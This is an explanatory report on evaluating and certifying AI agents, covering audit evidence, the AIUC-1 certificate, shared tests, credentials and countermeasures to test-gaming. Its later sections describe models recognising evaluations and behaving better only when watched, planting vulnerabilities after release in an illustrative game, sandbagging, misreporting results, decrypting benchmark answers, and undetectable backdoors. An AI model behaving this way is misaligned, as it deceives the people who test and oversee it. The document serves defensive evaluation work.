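Due diligence is most informative when it examines direct evidence. To check that a supplier reviews its staff's access every quarter, an accountant can ask the supplier or look at the completed reviews. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on asking. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published security claims at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. A buyer could ask to watch a supplier do the same. Checking ten claims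 would probably expose widespread invention but could easily miss a few gaps. If 30% of the claims lacked evidence, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If only 5% lacked evidence, the chance would be about 40%.

If an agent changes every week, the evidence has to be about the version running now. The insurer could ask for the logs and test results from the latest update, and rerun a few of the tasks itself. The Journal of Accountancy welcomes tools that collect evidence directly from a supplier's systems instead of relying on dozens of screenshots. The same kind of tool could record every change to an agent as it happens, though automation becomes a problem when software also writes the conclusions.

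Independence is harder to judge, because the accountant's client is the company under examination. That is also true of financial audits, so it doesn't make a report worthless. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes arrangements that put more pressure on the accountant. A software company might supply most of an accountant's clients, sell the examination as part of a package and set the fee, or impose a fixed deadline. Some contracts require the accountant to pay the software company for access to evidence. A buyer can ask who chose the accountant, who set the fee and how many such reports the accounting firm signs each year.

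An accountant is unlikely to examine an agent every week, so the supplier will do most of the testing. The known-answer letters that the insurer withholds keep part of the testing independent. The yearly examination could then cover whether the supplier ran its weekly tests and blocked updates that failed them.

Pawlicki recommends a new SOC 2 examination every year because controls lapse and staff leave. A yearly cycle suits password rules and background checks much better than it suits an agent's behaviour. Besides running its held-back letters at intervals, the insurer could run a short batch after each update and a longer one when the supplier replaces the model or adds a tool.

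None of this helps if nobody reads the results. Chio, whose company sells software for assessing suppliers, argues that buyers ask whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether it does what the report describes. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) similarly advises readers to evaluate a report's scope, the rigour of its tests and its findings. Both companies earn money from closer scrutiny, but the advice is sound, because a purchasing department that only records whether a report has arrived will accept a fabricated one as readily as a good one.

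Forvis Mazars suggests checking whether a firm can explain how it evaluated the supplier, to tell whether it did more than collect the document. The insurer's reviewer should be able to name the last version of the agent that anyone tested, say what has changed since, and point to the evidence for both. A reviewer who can't do that should have the authority to keep the agent away from live claims until somebody can.

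## Can a certificate or shared test replace a firm's own test?

A certificate can replace the parts of a test that would be the same for every customer, such as checking whether strangers can steer the agent with planted instructions. But it can't show how often the agent will misread a particular firm's documents. Even for the parts it can replace, its value depends on who ran the tests and whether the agent has changed since.

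### Why share a test

Suppose 100 insurers are considering the same document-processing agent, and each runs 30 trials without a failure. From its own results, each insurer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 9.5%. If they pooled their 3,000 trials, they could conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1%, provided they had tested the same configuration on similar documents. A single shared test would also let the supplier open its systems to one tester instead of 100.

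Certificates can also bring careful suppliers more business. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare them to the certificates that websites use to show they control a domain name. An agent's certificate could state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. If buyers prefer agents with such certificates, suppliers have a reason to build agents that qualify.

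However, careless suppliers want certificates too. At the invented prices in the lemons example, a buyer that can tell the difference pays $92 a job for careful work and $55 for careless work. A careless supplier with 10,000 jobs a year would gain $370,000 a year from a certificate it didn't deserve. Charging every applicant a fee won't keep such suppliers out, so the test has to be one they usually fail.

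Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be incompetent, may serve the companies they certify, or may not check anything. Their example is TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies. They cite research by Connolly and colleagues that found TRUSTe often did no checks, and a 2009 study by Edelman that found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A likely explanation is that a lax certificate appeals most to companies that couldn't earn trust any other way.

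They also caution that nobody can yet certify some properties, such as whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certificate for such a property would give buyers false confidence, even if the certifier was honest.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certificate specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and updates the standard every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the release of 15 July 2026. That release has 51 requirements in six areas:

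| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent, including with prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block answers that fall outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Limit the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each important change |
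| Society | 2 | Prevent people from using the agent for cyberattacks |

Most of these call for a policy or a safeguard. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, covering attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, misuse of tools, and risks that customers define. The insurer could use the last category by asking the supplier to add wrong bank account numbers to its list of risks, so that the outside tests cover them.

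Some protections are optional, so a supplier can earn the certificate without having a person review high-risk outputs or approve the agent's use of a sensitive tool beforehand. An insurer that assumes someone approves each payment therefore needs to check that the supplier requires it.

The July release also has requirements for agents that write software, such as keeping passwords out of the code they generate. An earlier revision, in January 2026, added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Two agents certified a few months apart may therefore have met different requirements.

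### Who tests and who audits

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. AIUC first looks for gaps in the supplier's policies and safeguards and helps the supplier close them. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks and other difficult situations. The auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

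The auditor has to review the live system's code, configuration and logs as well as paperwork, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that became a fully accredited assessor in November 2026. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers an audit of operational controls.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided AIUC retests the agent at least every three months (Fin, *AIUC-1 Certification*). Fin is a certified customer service agent. Other holders include Recraft (2025), which generates images, and Lovable, a coding platform that was one of the clients that left Delve. Gustafsson (2026) announced Lovable's certification in July in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, was certified in November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

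In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its public registry could display the AIUC-1 mark. This makes certified suppliers easier to find, but it adds no tests. The Alliance contributed to the standard, so a buyer shouldn't treat the listing as an independent assessment.

### What thousands of scenarios can show

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, says AIUC's library contains more than 5,000 scenarios, but that many are versions of the same attack, such as a planted instruction translated into another language.

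A clean result is much weaker evidence if many of the scenarios are versions of the same attack. If an agent passed 5,000 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.06%. If the library were 50 attacks in 100 versions each, and the agent treated every version of an attack alike, the bound would be 5.8%. Neither figure would apply to attacks that the library leaves out or to the insurer's ordinary letters.

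A certificate also may not cover the configuration a customer uses. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes two rounds of tests on Cursor's coding agents, with several thousand scenarios in total, using "a representative enterprise configuration". Cursor's customers can write their own rules and checks for the agents, so a customer with looser rules would be using a configuration that nobody had tested. Cursor makes the full report available, with its scope and detailed results, and a buyer should read that instead of relying on the announcement.

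An agent that changes every week will change about 13 times between quarterly tests. The standard requires a named person at the supplier to approve important changes, including a new model, major changes to the instructions and added or removed safeguards. It gives a change that moves test results by 10% as another example. But a fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% is well under 10%, and it means five times as many mistakes. Approval by the supplier's staff is also much weaker evidence than a new outside test.

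Mindgard found no published procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test. A buyer should ask whether the certificate stays valid while the supplier fixes the problem, and whether anyone will tell customers.

AIUC itself advises financial firms not to let a certificate replace their own judgment. It points out that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set the agent up properly. It recommends reviewing the agent with the data, tools and permissions the customer will use.

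### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

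AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. One of them, Kvist, similarly told Fortune (2025) that insurance is a way to align incentives when voluntary safety commitments fail.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. According to media reports that Mindgard cites without naming, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC sets the prices and earns a commission, which may depend partly on how high the claims are.

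As an invented example, suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC receives 15% of that, plus another 5% if claims are low. If the insurer had to pay a $2 million claim, AIUC would lose its $5,000 bonus but keep the other $15,000. If such claims kept coming, the insurer might end the partnership, which would hurt AIUC far more. But that could take years, and only insured agents can lead to claims. Small errors that customers never notice wouldn't lead to any.

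The comparison with credit ratings has limits too. Companies that wanted a good rating could turn to another agency if the first was too strict. A supplier seeking AIUC-1 can choose its auditor but not its technical tester, because AIUC tests every supplier itself. That advantage would shrink if a rival certificate became popular with buyers.

AIUC also helps customers close gaps, which may be a more immediate problem. This help probably makes agents safer, but AIUC then tests whether its own advice worked, after spending weeks with a paying customer. A separate tester would remove that conflict, and outside supervision could reduce it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. Whether the partnership makes the testing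 more independent will depend on who runs the tests and who can overrule AIUC.

AIUC could answer much of the criticism with figures. The most useful would show how many applicants fail, how many certified agents fail a quarterly test, and whether certified agents lead to fewer claims than similar uncertified agents. Without them, Zeltser's advice seems about right, which is to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls.

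AIUC acknowledges that even honest certification has a further risk, which is that firms relying on the same tests share the same blind spots. If a shared test misses a particular flaw 10% of the time, there is a 10% chance that every firm relying on it misses the flaw. If ten firms instead ran weaker tests of their own, each missing the flaw 70% of the time, the chance that all ten missed it would be under 3%, provided their misses were independent. But the others would benefit only if a firm that found the flaw reported it.

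### A certifier that keeps records

Mittal, whose lemons model appeared earlier, suggests relying less on the certifier's judgment by having the certifier record the test and publish a signed transcript, so that others can repeat it. For the insurer's agent, the transcript would need to include each letter, the agent's version and settings, the record the agent produced, and the score. A buyer could then rerun a few tasks to check the results.

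Spot-checks can be small. As with sampled cryptographic proofs, rerunning 29 randomly chosen passes would probably expose a transcript in which a tenth of the passes were really failures. A certifier that expects such checks has much less to gain from inventing results.

But the buyer needs access to the agent the certifier tested. If the supplier has changed it since then, a different result could be due to the change or to the certifier lying. A copy held in escrow would let the buyer find out which, as long as the supplier can deposit every part of the agent.

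Randomness also causes false alarms. If an honest agent gives the same result 98% of the time, a buyer that reruns 29 tasks has about a 44% chance of seeing at least one difference. The certifier should run each task several times and publish how much the results vary, so buyers can tell normal variation from an invented score.

Some tests can't be published, because they contain confidential material such as the insurer's letters or because a supplier could tune its agent to the public tasks. The certifier could instead publish hashes of the tasks and show each buyer a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, but it would need new tasks as more buyers saw the old ones. Tasks without a clear answer are also hard to check, because two reviewers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a sales agent misled the buyer.

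An accurate transcript can also mislead. A certifier might choose only easy letters, or run the test five times and publish only the best result. Registering the tasks and the number of runs in advance would make both harder. Each buyer would also prefer to leave the spot-checks to the others, so a group of buyers might do better to pay one person to check for all of them.

### Carrying a result as a digital credential

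A buyer's purchasing agent may need to check a certificate in seconds, without a person reading a report. It can do this with a digital credential, a small software-readable file signed by the certifier and containing the certifier's claims about an agent. The web standards body W3C publishes a common format, Verifiable Credentials, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible basis for certifying agents.

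Suppose a laboratory tests the supplier's sales agent and issues a credential. The credential contains the agent's public key, the version tested, a summary of the results and an expiry date. The check could then go like this:

1. The sales agent sends the credential to the purchasing agent.
2. The purchasing agent's software checks the laboratory's signature and the expiry date.
3. It looks up the laboratory's list of withdrawn credentials.
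4. It sends a random number, which the sales agent's software signs with the private key that matches the public key in the credential.
5. It compares the tested version and limits with what the deal requires.

The fourth step stops a stranger from copying the credential and presenting it as their own, but the supplier could still connect the same key to a different agent. Chan and colleagues list as an open question how a buyer can know that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. One answer is to create the key inside a TEE and include the expected measurement in the credential. The purchasing agent's software could then request an attestation report and check that the tested code holds the key.

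As with a signed agent card, the signature doesn't make the claims true, so the purchasing agent still needs a list of certifiers its principal trusts. Someone at the firm has to draw up that list and decide which results are good enough for each order size.

A credential may also be withdrawn too late. If the laboratory learns on Monday that the supplier has replaced the model but does not update its list until Friday, buyers will accept an outdated credential until then. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk. With quarterly testing, a certifier could issue credentials for three months instead of 12. If an agent failed or skipped a test, its credential would then expire without anyone having to withdraw it.

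### How stock exchanges test their members

Securities trading is an older example of shared testing. Computers at many competing firms send orders to the same exchange, and one faulty system can disrupt trading for everyone. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/584 therefore requires exchanges and other trading venues to have their members test these systems before they first connect, and again before they deploy or substantially update a trading system, algorithm or strategy.

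This conformance test checks whether the member's system works properly with the venue's. It covers sending, changing and cancelling orders, processing the data that the venue sends back, and handling problems such as a lost connection, a missing price feed or a restart during the day. The venue has to provide knowledgeable support staff and a test environment that is separate from live trading and includes instruments representing each class it trades.

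A system can pass and still trade badly, because the test doesn't examine whether the strategy is sensible. The regulation deals separately with the risk of an algorithm disrupting the market. Members have to certify that they tested for this and explain how. The venue supplies a realistic simulation or test instruments, but it doesn't have to run or grade the tests itself.

Other traders don't see the results either, since the venue gives its conformance test report only to the member concerned. They rely on the venue to keep out systems that haven't passed. This works partly because the venue controls who can connect and would suffer if a member's system disrupted its market.

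An online marketplace could use the same division of work for the server purchase. Before admitting an agent, it could check that the agent correctly interprets fields such as "deadline", cancels an order when told to, and stops if it loses contact with its principal's systems. It could repeat the test after each major update to the agent. The buyer would no longer need to check these things with every supplier, but it would still need to check whether the sales agent is honest about stock and whether its own agent bargains well.

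Trading venues can test each type of message because they define exactly what an order can contain. Testing is harder when agents negotiate in ordinary language, because they can phrase the same offer in countless ways. A marketplace could make its tests much more reliable by requiring the final terms in a fixed form, even if agents negotiate in free text.

### What to read on a certificate

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that even a rigorous evaluation may be of little use if the report is selective or leaves out context. The insurer should therefore look for the following in the certificate or the report behind it:

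| Item | What the insurer should look for |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and a version number or hash for the instructions, not just the product's name |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the tested agent could do everything the live one can, such as trigger payments |
| Scope | The kinds of document and attack tested, the release of the standard, and any optional requirements left out |
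| Tester | Who ran the tests, who paid, and whether they could examine the live system |
| Findings | The failures found, which ones the supplier fixed, and whether anyone retested them |
| Test date | The date of the latest technical test as well as the annual audit |
| Expiry | The end date, and whether a failed test ends the certificate sooner |
| Changes that void it | The updates that require a new test before the insurer can rely on the result again |

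The last row is the most likely to be missing. AIUC advises financial firms to reassess an agent after many kinds of change, including changes to its model, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and memory. It generally prefers to retest only the parts a change affects, if the supplier can show that the rest is untouched. Adding a payment tool might require new tests of tool use and permissions, while a new model could affect almost everything.

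If the certificate doesn't specify which changes void it, the insurer can put its own list in the contract. After any change on the list, the agent would go back to drafting records for a person to approve until it passed the relevant tests again.

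## How can the tested side game the test?

An agent's owner can game a test by showing the firm better behaviour than it will get in the deal. Even if the owner is honest, the agent itself may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Most of these tricks have a workable countermeasure. The exception is a hidden trigger planted in a model, which no feasible amount of testing is sure to find.

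Gaming can ruin a test even if it works only some of the time. In the trust game, a test that missed more than half of all cheats was no better than no test.

### What an owner can do

A supplier that knows the questions can prepare its agent for them. If the insurer uses the same letters every year, the supplier can adjust the agent until it handles all of those letters correctly, without improving how it handles any others. This may even happen by accident, because a supplier that fixes every mistake a customer reports will gradually tune its agent to that customer's test.

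The insurer can look for tuning by mixing old letters with new ones. Suppose the agent gets all 100 old letters right and 5 of 100 new ones wrong. If it were equally good at both, the chance of all five errors being on new letters would be only about 3%.

An owner can also treat known testers differently. The best-known case is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode, as Kovařík and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper on AI testing. Checking that the tested car ran the same software as the cars on sale wouldn't have exposed this, because they all had the software that detected the test. For the same reason, an attestation report can match even when the agent treats testers better than customers.

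Testers often announce themselves, so a supplier of AI agents may not need to detect a test. A trial agreement gives the dates of the trial and the expected number of requests, and the trial may run on a separate copy of the service. The supplier could use a better model for those requests or have staff correct the answers. The firm still needs the agreement for legal reasons, but it can add permission for unannounced tests. For example, the insurer might reserve the right to send up to 100 test letters through its normal account at any time during the year. The supplier would know to expect tests, but not which letters were tests.

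A supplier can more easily change the agent after it passes the test. It can do this through a series of small updates that each seem too minor to report.

A patient supplier can fill 30 orders of $500 properly and then cheat on the first order for $20,000. The good record is real, so inspecting it more closely won't help. If honest work earns a 10% profit, the 30 small orders earned the supplier $1,500, while taking payment for the large one and delivering nothing earns $20,000. A record of small deals is therefore a good reason to trust a supplier with a large one only if the supplier would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

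### Why an agent might act differently in a test

Kovařík and colleagues argue that an agent could undermine a test even if no one planned for it to. The agent would need a goal that conflicts with the tester's, the ability to plan, and enough understanding of its situation to tell tests from real use. It would only have to act as if it were reasoning strategically, and they don't claim that it would be conscious or have desires.

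A system can game a test without any reasoning. Researchers who were evolving digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, wanted to avoid ones that multiplied quickly, so they measured the organisms' speed during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Training a language model to pass tests could have a similar effect.

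Kovařík and colleagues also reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning in a test where, according to the documentation, a high biology score would prevent the model's release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct ones. That was the right decision, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

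### The evaluation game, step by step

Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a company considering an AI coding assistant to show how much depends on whether an AI can recognize a test. The company will run 1,000 tests and, only if every test is clean, release the assistant and use it 10,000 times. On each task, the assistant can write secure code or plant a vulnerability. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to plant vulnerabilities once it is in use.

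In the first version, a misaligned assistant plants a vulnerability 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is very reassuring. The upper bounds given earlier for clean trials also assume that the failure rate is the same in tests as in real use.

In the second version, the assistant recognises every test. It behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and can then plant a vulnerability in all 10,000 real tasks. The company has learned nothing about the assistant's intentions, so the chance that it is misaligned is still 50%.

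In the third version, the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember having been through testing. It therefore has to choose one rate, p, at which to plant vulnerabilities in both. Say it gains 1 for each vulnerability it plants after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities it would then plant. The best rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it passes about 37% of the time and plants about 10 vulnerabilities if it does. A clean result lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%.

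In this version, adding tests doesn't make a misaligned assistant less likely to pass. The assistant cheats less often as the number of tests grows, so it still passes about 37% of the time but does less harm. A similar agent tested on the insurer's 300 letters would cheat on about 33 of the next 10,000, compared with 10 if it were tested on 1,000.

In the fourth version, the assistant occasionally sees a sign that reveals whether a task is a test or real. If tests often contain signs, the assistant will assume a task without one is real and may cheat on it, so tests without signs can still catch it. It is worse if some real tasks contain a sign that no test does, because the assistant can then behave well until it sees one. With the payoffs above, waiting is its best strategy whenever more than about one real task in 1,000 contains such a sign, and adding tests only gives it more reason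 to wait.

| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance that it passes | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell, and picks the best rate | 37% | 10 |
| Waits for a sign found in one real task in 500 | 100% | 20 |

The last version no longer assumes that the company always notices harm. A misaligned assistant could then cause only harm that looks like an honest mistake or goes undetected, and no number of tests would expose it.

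Kovařík and colleagues present these as illustrations, and a real agent is unlikely to calculate an optimal rate of cheating. Recognising a test also can't give an agent a skill it lacks, so this is a bigger problem for the insurer's check for honesty than for its check that the agent can read handwriting.

### How often models recognise tests

Leading models now recognise many of the tests their developers give them. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counted if it scored at least 6, which meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice.

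So recognition affected what the model did, at least in the judge's view. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test poses a different problem from one that becomes more honest. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless, and the 43% figure doesn't measure how well it does that.

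A model's words also don't reliably show whether it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness of tests and reasoning about being graded were significant and "not always verbalized". A firm that searches an agent's transcripts for remarks about testing will therefore miss some cases.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it "very tentative". It also measures how models behave when they are told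 about a test, rather than when they work that out for themselves.

Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to overlook. When automatic graders marked some of its runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected that the graders were faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes realised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A buyer reading the score would have overestimated its research skills.

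All these figures come from staged audits and benchmarks, which may be easier to recognise than a batch of ordinary insurance letters. They don't show how often a supplier's agent would recognise a customer's trial, but they make it unsafe to assume that it wouldn't.

### Sellers that plan to cheat

Agents may also look for weaknesses in the rules of a market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, now an old model. Each market lasted ten rounds, and they ran every condition five times.

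A good product cost the seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The platform fixed the prices, but sellers could advertise a poor product as a good one. Doing so raised the seller's profit from $4 to $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Before paying, buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings.

To measure manipulation, Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in each round and kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory. Each question described a weakness in the rating system and offered two choices, one of which exploited it. For the early window, they told sellers that buyers couldn't yet see their history and asked whether they would sell low quality during that time or high quality to make a good first impression. Sellers chose low quality 43.4% of the time.

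| Weakness in the rating system | Share of answers that exploited it |
|---|---|
| In the last round, there is no reputation left to lose | 100% |
| A new identity wipes out bad reviews | 63.4% |
| New sellers have no history yet | 43.4% |
| Cutting prices builds up a high rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

These are stated intentions, not observed cheating. The sellers' instructions probably made them more common by setting profit as the sole objective and allowing sellers to advertise any quality. In the market itself, sellers passed off a poor product as a good one in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%.

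Sellers cheated less than their incentives would suggest. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well ratings work when buyers are selective.

Lei and colleagues then added a rule that let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. A seller could stake $8 on a product advertised as good, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if it was false. A seller caught cheating this way lost $2 ($6 from the sale minus the $8 deposit), so cheating earned less than honesty whenever buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Under this rule, false sales fell to 14 out of about 462 per run, or 3%. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' total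 gain nearly doubled.

The deposits didn't always help. In further runs, the researchers let sellers message each other and posted bad financial news in their channel. With deposits, sellers made no false sales per run after news of higher platform fees and 1 after a warning about debts. After news of a price war, they made 8, compared with 9.8 without deposits. With only five runs of each kind, that last comparison suggests only that deposits may fail when competition reduces profits.

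The unanimous answer about the last round matches experience with human sellers. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. A company buying servers should therefore be careful about the last order under a contract as well as the first, for instance by withholding part of the payment until everything has arrived.

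### Hidden triggers that testing can't find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant one that testing can't feasibly detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, and it sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

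The first of their two main results applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "decline". The hidden rule responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers therefore has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several triggers can't make a new one.

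The second result is stronger but covers only certain simple types of model. In these, a tester can't detect the backdoor even by examining the model's weights and training data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and the standard method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. An unlimited search would find the triggers, but it would take too long for any tester to complete.

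Such backdoors matter less in ordinary commerce than they might seem to. The proofs show that they are possible, but not that any supplier has planted one, and the second result doesn't cover large language models. A dishonest supplier has easier options, such as changing the agent's instructions after the trial. A backdoor also doesn't undermine the insurer's measured error rate, because ordinary letters almost never contain a trigger by chance.

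A backdoor in an agent is dangerous when an outsider can choose what the agent reads and profit from its decision, as an insurance claimant or loan applicant can. A company buying servers has less to fear from a backdoor in the supplier's sales agent, because the supplier already controls that agent and doesn't need a secret way to influence it. Backdoors are therefore a concern mainly in agents that a firm hires to make decisions about outsiders.

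Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common way of planting backdoors can't provide this kind of secrecy. The attacker hides the rule in the labels of the training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor of this kind both worked and resisted reconstruction.

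That is more useful to investigators after an attack than to a buyer before one, because the defender needs full access to the model and a supply of known triggers, and a buyer normally has neither. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors planted in other ways, including through the random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result.

Since finding a backdoor may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable one without finding it. Checking that the supplier trained the model correctly would help, but only if the check also covered the random numbers used in training. A little extra training may not be enough, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a trigger if the defender knows how large the trigger's changes are. The bank could similarly round every loan request to the nearest $100, but a dishonest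 trainer who expected this could hide the trigger somewhere else.

### Matching each trick with a countermeasure

| How the tested side games the test | Best countermeasure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the agent to a known test | New tasks drawn from recent real work | The firm runs out of unused tasks |
| Treating known testers differently | Unannounced tests through an ordinary account | The tasks themselves look like tests |
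| Changing the agent after it passes | Binding the test to the live version, with repeat tests after updates | The change is in a part that the check doesn't cover |
| Behaving well until the stakes rise | A penalty larger than the gain from cheating | The supplier disappears or can't pay |
| An agent that recognises tests | Checking a random sample of live work | The harm has already happened |
| A hidden trigger | No good answer from testing | Someone with the key uses it |

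Tests that resemble live traffic help against several of these, and the most realistic test uses live traffic itself. The insurer can let the agent process real letters, then pick some at random and have its own staff process them again. Because the insurer picks the letters after the agent has finished, neither the agent nor its owner can tell in advance which ones will be checked. This works even against the assistant in the evaluation game that waits for a sign. If an agent cheats on 20 letters out of 10,000, checking 500 gives the insurer about a 64% chance of catching at least one case, and checking 1,500 gives about 96%. The staff must be able to recognise cheating, and the insurer should hold large payments until the check is complete.

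The right penalty depends on how often the firm catches cheats. If it catches one in four, a supplier that would gain $5,000 by cheating needs to face a penalty of more than $20,000. A deposit is better than a promise to pay, because a supplier that plans to disappear won't keep the promise.

Sampling won't reveal a hidden trigger until somebody uses it, and an attacker might need to use it only once, on a very large claim. A better test can't rule that out, but the insurer can make sure that no single decision by the agent releases a large payment, for example by having a person or a separate system check the claim against the policy first.

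## What does testing cost, and when are other protections cheaper?

Testing an agent on short tasks with known answers may cost only a few hundred dollars in model use, though staff time can cost several times as much. For small purchases that a firm can cancel or return, a spending cap and payment on delivery are cheaper than testing and usually protect the firm better. Testing is worth more when the agent will hold confidential data, when its mistakes would go unnoticed for months, or when the supplier couldn't pay for the damage.

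### What each side pays

The buyer needs staff to choose the tasks, write the answer key and check the results. The supplier may have to set up a separate copy of its agent. Both need someone to read the trial agreement, and one of them has to pay for the model and the hosting. Hosting can be cheap. The protected server in Jin and colleagues' guardrail experiment cost about $140 a month.

Delay can cost more than any of this. If the insurer expected the agent to save it $100,000 a year, a four-week trial would cost it about $7,700 in lost savings.

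Testing can expose the supplier's secrets, which may be its largest cost even though that cost has no set price. A buyer who learned the seller's $12,000 minimum for the Honda could pay up to $3,000 less than the asking price. Testing also uses up the buyer's test letters.

### The price of running an agent

Testing an agent on a short task typically costs a dollar or two per attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks such as coding and customer service, or $1.84 per attempt, based on figures in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating every task eight times to measure reliability would raise the total to about $320,000.

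Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) reports median costs of $0.44 for an airline customer service task and $3.26 for fixing a software fault. Fixing a fault could cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. Privacy tests of agents that serve several users averaged about $0.24 a run in *PiSAs* (July 2026).

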